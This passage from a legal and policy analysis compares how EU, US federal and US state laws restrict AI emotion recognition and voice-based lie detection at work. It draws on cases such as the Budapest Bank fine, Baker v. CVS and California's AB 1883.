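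Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors as well as to the employers and schools that use the systems. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Violations fall under the highest tier of fines, which Scott puts at 7% of a company's global turnover.

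Emotion recognition anywhere else counts as high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. Vendors of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage the risks, check the quality of their training data, allow for human oversight and document how accurate the system is. Annex III also lists as high-risk polygraphs "or similar tools" used by the police (point 6) and by migration, asylum and border authorities (point 7), where other law permits them.

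Article 50(3) also requires anyone who uses a permitted emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. It exempts systems that the law allows for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so it would not oblige the police to tell a suspect that software was analysing his voice.

Lawmakers explained the ban in recital 44, one of the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for an EU law but create no duties themselves. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. They also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the systems' intrusiveness.

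The evidence on voices supports all three criticisms. Many voice features vary from one recording to the next, anger and joy raise the same ones, and models that detect depression often do much worse at a second clinic. The recital also says that emotional expression varies considerably across cultures, but this claim is weaker for voices, since listeners are only somewhat worse at recognizing emotion in speakers from other cultures. Lawmakers may have been thinking mostly of faces, because the Commission cited a review of facial movements when it later explained the doubts about accuracy.

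### What counts as emotion recognition in a voice

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They do not bind the courts, but national regulators draw on them. For example, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists voice software that tracks call-centre workers' anger as a banned use in its *Prohibited practices*. The table applies the guidelines to several uses of voice software.

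| Use | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a call-centre worker's tone | Banned | It infers emotion at work |
| Showing trainees their own results | Allowed | Managers must not see the results or use them in assessments |
| Rating a customer's tone | High-risk, with notice | The customer is not at work |
| Rating a candidate's tone in a job interview | Banned | Recruitment counts as the workplace |
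| Analysing a transcript of a worker's words | Outside the ban | Text is not biometric data |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Outside the ban | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Screening staff for burnout or depression | Banned | The medical exception does not extend to it |
| Noting that someone raised their voice | Outside the ban | It becomes emotion recognition only if the software infers a feeling from it |

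The transcript row is an inference from the Commission's example of software that analyses the sentiment of a written article, which does not count as biometric, whereas analysing how someone types does. A program that transcribes a call and then scores only the words seems not to be biometric either. A program built on speech embeddings is biometric, because an embedding comes from the sound and contains the tone as well as the words. It would come under the ban even if most of its accuracy came from the words.

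The fatigue exclusion is hard to apply to voices. MetLife's software, which shows agents a coffee cup when they sound tired, would seem to fall outside the ban because tiredness is a physical state. But tired people and sad people both tend to speak slowly and flatly. If the cup also appears when agents are sad, the software is detecting sadness and labelling it as tiredness. The Commission rules out such relabelling for attitudes, so software that detects an "angry attitude" counts as detecting anger. The Commission gives no test for telling fatigue from low mood.

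Scott points out a practical problem for call centres, where one program often processes both sides of a call. The Commission discusses a similar case, a system for detecting aggression in a football crowd that also picks up the security staff. It considers such a system outside the ban if the main aim is not to assess the employees and the operator protects them from any effects. A call centre could rely on the same reasoning if it analysed only the customer's side of the call, but a dashboard that scored both speakers would break the ban.

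Companies that sell general-purpose voice assistants may also have duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, extends the Commission's interpretation to systems outside the workplace. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its documentation and marketing consistently exclude high-risk uses. Advertising an assistant's ability to sense a user's mood would therefore probably bring it within the rules. Adding a human reviewer would not exempt it.

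A dispute over the word "biometric" could narrow the ban. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission relies on the difference. But *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that under recital 14 of the Act, its definition should be read in light of the GDPR's. If a court read it that way, a program that kept only average pitch and loudness might escape the ban because those numbers do not identify anyone. A program that kept an embedding, which can encode the speaker's identity, probably would not escape, regardless of how much either program reveals about emotion.

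### Lie detection and the word "intentions"

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions, and Recital 44 does not mention intentions either. This difference matters for lie detection because lying is arguably closer to an intention than to an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions. The law firm Freshfields takes the opposite view in *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025), citing paragraph 245 of the guidelines.

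Freshfields is right about the guidelines. In paragraph 245 the European Commission reads the ban as "including both AI systems identifying or inferring emotions or intentions", and in paragraph 247 it says both words should be read broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum itself reports that the Dutch data protection authority also thinks the ban covers intentions. A company could still argue in court, with some force, that lawmakers deliberately left "intentions" out of the ban, since they included the word in another article. No guideline can rule out that argument.

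Voice stress devices would probably come under the ban even if it covered only emotions. Their makers claim to detect lies by detecting stress, and the Commission says that an employer may not use AI to measure anxiety from stress levels unless the stress creates a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines. It also lists lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition. An employer could not use the safety exception to investigate a theft, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health and excludes theft and fraud. How "intentions" is interpreted matters more for a product like Clearspeed's, which reports a level of risk rather than an emotion.

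Whether the ban applies depends on who is being questioned. A European police force that screened job applicants with the CVSA, as Californian agencies have done, would break the ban if the device counts as AI. A machine that only draws a chart for an examiner to read may not count. The same force could use the device on a suspect if other law allowed it, and an insurer could use similar software on a customer making a claim. But tests of these devices give no reason to expect them to work better on suspects or claimants than on applicants.

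### The Budapest Bank fine

Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR against software that analysed callers' emotions. The case is the most detailed example of how a European regulator has treated such software.

According to the European Data Protection Board's online summary *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night a program searched the new recordings for keywords, guessed each caller's emotional state, and ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Staff used the list to decide whom to call back, and the bank kept the results for 45 days. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports that the program also measured silences,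 interruptions, speed, volume and tone. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its staff.

The bank did not tell callers about the analysis, saying that this would make the introduction to each call too long. Customers had no way to object, and the bank's own impact assessment had classed the processing as a high risk to their rights but offered no real protection. In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. Enforcement Tracker's *Budapest Bank Zrt*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, still ranks the fine as the largest of 75 in Hungary.

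DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* (2022) reports that the authority found the software poor at predicting customers' emotions. The authority thought companies may assess people's emotions with AI only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. It also reasoned that software too weak to achieve the bank's aim could not be a proportionate way of pursuing it. The authority wanted a separate weighing of interests for the employees because of their subordinate position. The decision therefore already contains both of the justifications in recital 44.

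Lewis Silkin's lawyers criticise the authority for treating the ranking as automated decision-making, since an employee reviewed the flagged calls before anyone rang a customer. Their objection is reasonable, because the GDPR's rule concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and a reviewer who listens to the call has evidence beyond the score. But the review could help only callers whom the program had ranked highly, so an angry customer at the bottom of the list was unlikely to get a call.

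The AI Act would ban the bank from using the program to rate its staff by their emotions. Using it to rank customers would be high-risk but lawful, as long as the bank told them about it and complied with the GDPR.

### A warning in Italy and a delay for high-risk systems

The closest a regulator seems to have come to enforcing the workplace ban is a case about written messages. On 14 May 2026 the Italian data protection authority issued a formal warning to Myndoor, a start-up whose plug-in estimates workers' stress from the messages they send in Slack and Teams. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), employers buy the plug-in and workers choose whether to use it. An employer could ask for a weekly report on its workers' overall stress if at least ten of them were using the plug-in.

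Only one company had received such a report, and the authority did not find that the company could have identified anyone from it. The authority imposed no fine. But it could not rule out that another employer might identify workers from the figures, and it told Myndoor to prevent employers from accessing workers' data, even indirectly, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026).

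The authority cited Article 5(1)(f), although the Commission interprets the ban as not covering text. The authority's formal warning is based on other law, mainly the GDPR and Italian rules from 1970 that forbid employers to collect information irrelevant to someone's work. The authority considers a worker's emotional state to be such information. In Italy, an employer who analysed transcripts instead of tone might therefore avoid the AI Act's ban but still break the law. The Act expressly lets member states protect workers more strongly than it does, so the legality of transcript analysis could differ between countries.

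Lawmakers have postponed most of the duties for uses outside work and education. They did this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason for the delay that companies did not yet have the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply.

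The delay does not affect the workplace ban. It also appears not to affect the duty to inform people, because *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists only one transparency duty as postponed, and it is a different one. Until December 2027, a company can therefore analyse its customers' tone without documenting the software's accuracy under the AI Act, provided it tells them and meets the GDPR's requirements. The delay also covers lie detectors for police and border authorities.

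### Comparing the rules with the evidence

The ban covers inferring emotions from tone of voice but not from text, although words are usually a better guide to mood, as they were among the students in Texas. An employer who wants to know how staff feel can therefore switch from analysing tone to analysing text, which is permitted, and get somewhat more accurate results.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the ban. If lawmakers wanted to stop employers relying on bad measurements, it makes some sense to ban inferences from tone, which are weaker than those from words, though predictions from words are also too weak for judging an individual. If they wanted to protect workers from intrusion, they left out words, the more revealing source. The distinction also fits only software that uses either tone or words, and most modern systems use both.

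For medical uses, the wording of the Act refers only to what a system is intended for, not to whether it works. The Commission partly makes up for this by limiting therapeutic uses at work to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. For medical devices, those requirements include clinical evidence. This is a sensible safeguard, but there is little good evidence to assess, because few studies of voice and mental health have validated their results on an independent sample.

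The safety exception has no equivalent safeguard. The Commission requires an explicit need, limits on time and scale, and a check that no less intrusive method would work. It suggests a written expert opinion as one possible protection, but it sets no accuracy threshold. Suppose a chemical plant monitored voices for dangerous levels of stress, which occurred in ten of every 1,000 shifts. If the software were as accurate as Kintsugi's is for depression, it would flag seven of the ten dangerous shifts and 257 safe ones, so about 3% of its alarms would be right. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such a system was not necessary for safety because it would hardly improve it. It would help if the Commission said so and asked for error rates from the workplace being monitored.

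The rules for systems used on customers require vendors to document accuracy, but a vendor could truthfully report how well its software matches listeners' votes on the emotion they heard. A bank would not learn from that figure how often callers labelled "angry" felt angry. The documentation would be more useful if vendors stated where the labels came from and reported results on phone calls from speakers who were not in the training data.

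The Act's rules match the evidence least well for lie detection. Voice stress devices have repeatedly performed at about chance level, yet the Act would let the police use comparable AI tools in interrogations, subject to the postponed duties. Some national laws may be stricter, since the Act permits these tools only where other law does. The Act bans depression software from workplaces, although many studies find that it performs better than chance.

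### Objections from companies and their lawyers

The most practical objection is that giving notice is awkward. Budapest Bank raised this objection in 2022, and contact centres now face the same issue. The trade publication CX Today thinks that almost no automated phone menus tell callers that a system will infer their emotions from their voices, and it argues that a privacy policy on a website is not enough. One extra sentence would not lengthen a call much. Companies are probably more reluctant because some customers would object, although the duty to give notice exists partly to let customers do so.

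Companies also complain, with more justification, that the categories are unclear. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes vendors that offer to measure sentiment, frustration, engagement, stress and empathy, sometimes from words and sometimes from the voice. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods as well as emotions, or a meeting transcriber that can infer emotions as a secondary function. Vendors cause part of this confusion because they rarely show that "engagement" and "empathy" are separate things their software can tell apart. A company buying such a product cannot determine whether the ban applies without knowing which inputs the product uses.

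Another defence is that the software benefits workers. Myndoor told the Italian authority that its plug-in's only purpose was to support users' mental wellbeing, and that employers had no access to anyone's personal data. The authority accepted that workers could choose to use such a service themselves, but objected to the report for the employer. The Commission takes a similar position on voice software for training, which workers may use if the results are not shared with the people who decide on pay and promotion. Both positions allow tools that help workers, but exclude the part of the product that an employer would be most willing to pay for.

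### Unreliable science or unequal power

Recital 44 contains two arguments for the ban, and better software would weaken only one of them. The previous section's rule for acting on a score, p × B > (1 − p) × H, includes only the harm from mistakes, H. With good enough software, p, the probability that the inference is right, approaches 1 and the objection based on mistakes disappears.

The argument from power adds a harm that occurs when the inference is correct. An employee who is angry with her manager, and whose employer knows it from her voice, may lose a promotion although the software made no mistake. If C is the harm of a correct inference, the condition becomes

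p × (B − C) > (1 − p) × H.

If C is larger than B, the benefit of acting on a correct inference, the left side is negative and no level of accuracy can justify acting. On this view, the ban rests on a judgement that even correct readings of workers' emotions usually do more harm than good, because employers get most of the benefit and workers cannot easily refuse.

The limits of the ban fit this argument better than the scientific one. If unreliability were a sufficient reason, lawmakers should have banned using the same software on customers, whose emotions it reads no better, and should not have made a medical exception without requiring proof that the software works. The Commission also tolerates training tools, which makes sense only if the concern is what an employer might do with the results. In a joint opinion cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection authorities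 called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research.

Unequal power does not fully explain the rules either. A suspect in a police station or an asylum seeker at a border has less power than a call-centre worker, and may lose far more from a wrong result. Lawmakers may have expected courts and criminal procedure to protect such people, or given more weight to public security. But both arguments for the workplace ban apply at least as strongly to police lie detectors.

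The scientific argument against emotion recognition may also hold for longer than engineers expect. If Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is right, even better software could not reliably identify a feeling from a recording of the voice alone. But psychologists dispute the theory, and a ban based on it could be challenged whenever a vendor produced a better result.

The most plausible way to improve accuracy is to fit a model to one person, which requires many recordings of that person and reports of how they felt. Employers are among the few organisations that record the same people every day for years, and they could ask staff for the reports. Improving accuracy this way would mean monitoring workers more closely, which would strengthen the argument based on employers' power over them.

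## United States laws on lie detectors and emotion-reading tools

The United States barred most private employers from using voice stress analysers in 1988, more than 35 years before the European Union restricted emotion recognition at work. The 1988 ban covers only lie detection, and no federal law deals specifically with software that infers emotions. Some states restrict such software. From January 2027, California will bar employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, and Illinois has barred therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states since August 2025. All these bans apply however accurate the software is.

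### The federal law of 1988

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* defines lie detectors to include the polygraph, the voice stress analyzer, the psychological stress evaluator (the name of Dektor's 1971 device) and any similar device used "for the purpose of rendering a diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty. Private employers may not require, request or suggest such a test, ask about the results of a test that someone else gave, or punish an employee or applicant who refuses or fails one.

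The Labor Department's regulations (eCFR, 2026) are stricter about voice devices. Any system that uses voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector, even if it gives no opinion about honesty. A vendor therefore can't avoid the ban by reporting "stress" and leaving the conclusion to the employer. The vendor could argue that its product analyses the voice in some other way, and a court would then have to consider what the employer used it for. The regulations don't cover written and oral "honesty tests", including machine-scored ones, so software that judged honesty from typed answers might be legal.

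Employers also may not pretend to give a polygraph test, or leave a polygraph in an interrogation room to frighten someone into confessing. They therefore cannot use a fake polygraph test to deter lying, as voice stress devices seemed to do in the Oklahoma jail.

Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2006* (2024), the Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, so California prisons and police forces could screen applicants with the CVSA. The federal government may also test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes.

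Private employers investigating a theft or similar loss may test only employees who had access to the property and whom they reasonably suspect. Security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding sensitive sites or valuables, and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some staff and applicants. In all these cases, the Act allows only the polygraph, so private employers may not use voice stress analysers on their staff. The Act does not protect customers, so an insurer may analyse a claimant's voice without breaking it.

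### Massachusetts and the CVS interviews

Federal law lets states adopt stricter rules. The ban in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 19B* covers any device or written examination used for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception". An employer therefore can't defend itself by showing that its device doesn't work. The law also protects applicants for police jobs, whom the federal Act doesn't cover. People can sue for at least $500 per violation, and a manager who allows repeated violations can go to jail for up to 90 days. Every job application must include a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful as a condition of employment.

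In 2023 Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS under this law. He had applied for a supply-chain job in January 2021 and taken an interview through HireVue, a video platform that scores applicants. His *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, whose software tracks expressions such as fear and contempt, and also used voice intonation and inflection.

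The complaint's strongest evidence about lie detection was HireVue's marketing, which suggested that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection". Its other evidence was weaker. For example, HireVue could ask applicants what integrity meant to them, but interviewers often ask such questions without claiming to detect lies.

Judge Patti Saris refused CVS's request to dismiss the claim about the missing notice. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*, she reasoned that the notice would have made Baker more critical of the interview, although it would not have told him that it was a lie detector test. She did not decide whether the interview was a lie detector test.

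In July 2024 the parties announced a tentative settlement of Baker's own claims, in which he would not seek to represent other applicants (*Notice of Tentative Settlement*, 2024). HR Dive (2024) reports that the notice gave no details of payments or of changes at CVS. The case therefore did not establish that CVS had used a lie detector or that HireVue's software could detect lies.

According to the digest *Employment* (2025), the court that ruled on JPMorgan's HireVue interviews treated the employer's purpose as decisive. HireVue's claims about detecting the truth mattered only as evidence of what JPMorgan was doing, and JPMorgan's use of the interviews was not enough to show an unlawful purpose. The court also accepted that an employer would probably break the law by using even a silly method to check honesty. A tool's accuracy is therefore irrelevant, but applicants rarely know how an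 employer used their scores, so the employer's purpose is hard to prove.

Lawyers can avoid this difficulty by suing over the missing notice. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that Baker's law firm filed two such class actions within two months of his settlement. In *Massachusetts Employers*, Kokodis and Melnick complain of a surge of suits over "technical violations". They have a point, since an employer can break the notice rule without analysing anyone's voice or face.

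### California's ban on inferring emotions

California's Assembly Bill 1883 restricts a type of inference rather than a purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) and the official text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). The bill sets no start date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one should apply from 1 January 2027.

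The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also bans using them to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behaviour, other than by a person watching them directly.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, quotes a letter from the union federation that sponsored it. The letter describes call-centre software at MetLife and Humana that checked whether workers sounded happy and receptive and reported to supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions. The law will ban this use if the software infers emotion from tone.

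The ban has two exemptions. One covers work on aircraft or on products for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. The other covers safety. The April version of the bill did not let employers use emotion-inferring AI even for safety, but lawmakers later removed that limit. Under the final text, employers may use a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This most naturally means that a safety tool may infer emotions, but a court could still decide that the clause only protects ordinary safety equipment such as cameras.

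The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not specify whether violations are counted per worker, per call or per day. If the state counted one per worker, a call centre with 200 employees would face at most $100,000 in penalties, although the law also mentions punitive damages and legal fees.

Sources disagree about whether employees can sue under the law. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says that they can, while the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883* says that amendments removed this right. The final text supports the hospital association, since it authorises only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the law, though one sentence still refers to employees recovering a penalty. Employees might try to use a separate California law that lets them sue for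 some labour penalties on the state's behalf.

### California and the European Union compared

| Point | EU ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Workers, job applicants and students | Employees |
| Who must comply | Employers, schools and vendors | Employers, including state and local agencies |
| Biometric data required | Yes | No |
| Emotions inferred from text | Outside the ban | Banned |
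| Lie detection | Disputed, but probably banned if it relies on stress | Not mentioned |
| Medical exception | Yes | No |
| Safety exception | Yes, with an explicit need | Yes, with no stated test |
| Maximum penalty | 7% of global turnover | $500 per violation, with possible punitive damages |
| Start | February 2025 | January 2027 |

California's definition of a surveillance tool includes "communications", so the law covers software that infers employees' moods from emails, chat messages or call transcripts. It fits the evidence better than the EU ban, which employers can avoid by analysing text instead of tone of voice.

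The law protects employees, but its definition of an employee, "a person employed by an employer", seems to leave out job applicants. A Californian company could therefore still score applicants' enthusiasm from their voices, which the EU forbids. The April version also covered independent contractors, but business groups objected, and the final text does not mention contractors.

The law probably does not cover customers either, because a program that analyses only the caller is not used "on employees". This is less clear if one program processes both sides of a call, because the ban refers to "an individual's" emotional state, not "an employee's".

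For public agencies, AB 1883 partly closes a gap in the 1988 Act. A prison that used an AI program to infer stress from a guard's voice would violate AB 1883 if stress counts as an emotional state, a term the law does not define. The prison could still use the program on applicants or prisoners. Like the EU's law, AB 1883 may not cover the CVSA if the CVSA does not count as AI.

The weakest part of the California law is its safety exception. It has none of the conditions that the European Commission sets, so an employer could claim that a program that monitors tone of voice protects against workplace violence, without any evidence that it predicts violence.

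### Employers' and vendors' objections

A business coalition that included TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the Assembly committee that the bill would prevent legitimate uses, such as detecting shouting or calls for help, spotting unsafe driving and flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments feared that courts might apply the bill to ordinary security cameras, ID badges or programs such as Slack.

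These objections were stronger against earlier versions of the ban, which also restricted facial recognition and inferences about gait and protected activities. Loudness is not an emotion, so the final ban should not affect software that detects shouting unless it labels the speaker as angry. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that flags inappropriate behaviour. A program that looks for insults in a transcript might be legal, but one that flags a "hostile" tone is probably inferring an emotion.

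After the Senate vote, the Farm Bureau still described the bill as severely restraining tools that monitor productivity or access to worksites. The text does not support this, because the bill bans such tools only if they use AI to infer emotions or collect neural data. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* also reads the bill as leaving most workplace surveillance legal.

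### Illinois and other states

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, restricts AI in therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make independent treatment decisions, conduct therapy with clients or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

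The ban on detection applies to any type of data, so it covers the words of a session as well as the sound. It has no exception for software that a therapist finds useful or that a study has validated. The Act's definition of a licensed professional appears to exclude physicians, so a family doctor who screened patients with a program like Kintsugi's might not break this law.

Another Illinois law requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting certain biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. Job applicants sued HireVue under this act in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge let most of their claims proceed, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video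 Interview Platform* (2024). The case did not determine whether HireVue broke the law, because the applicants dropped it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

A company might avoid the privacy law by measuring only pitch and pauses, which, unlike a voiceprint, do not identify the speaker. Maryland's restriction on facial recognition in job interviews does not cover voices.

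### Bans regardless of accuracy

The 1988 Act would ban a voice stress analyser even if it detected every lie. The Californian committee called inferring emotions "scientifically questionable", but it described the accuracy of these tools as an open question and supported restricting them regardless. Under this approach, officials do not have to judge error rates that vendors seldom publish, and a vendor cannot escape the ban by producing a better result on its own recordings.

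The drawback of a ban is that it can block a tool that works. In the workplace, this drawback is small if the previous section's argument about unequal power is right. That argument is weaker for therapists, whose job is to help the client. Illinois could have let therapists use validated software with the client's consent and kept the final judgement with the therapist. But no voice product is yet backed by strong enough evidence for the ban to be a large loss.

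Consent laws are based on a different assumption, that people can protect themselves if they are told about the analysis. A job applicant may feel unable to refuse, while a customer who can go elsewhere has more choice. The explanation these laws require need not include error rates.

American law does require evidence in some places, such as medical-device review. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that advertise without a reasonable basis for their claims. From July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1883, will require a person to use other relevant information to corroborate any dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies primarily on an automated system. If an employer disciplined someone mainly because of a score for "engagement", a reviewer would need other evidence, such as call recordings or customer complaints,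 but the employer would not have to show how often the software is wrong.
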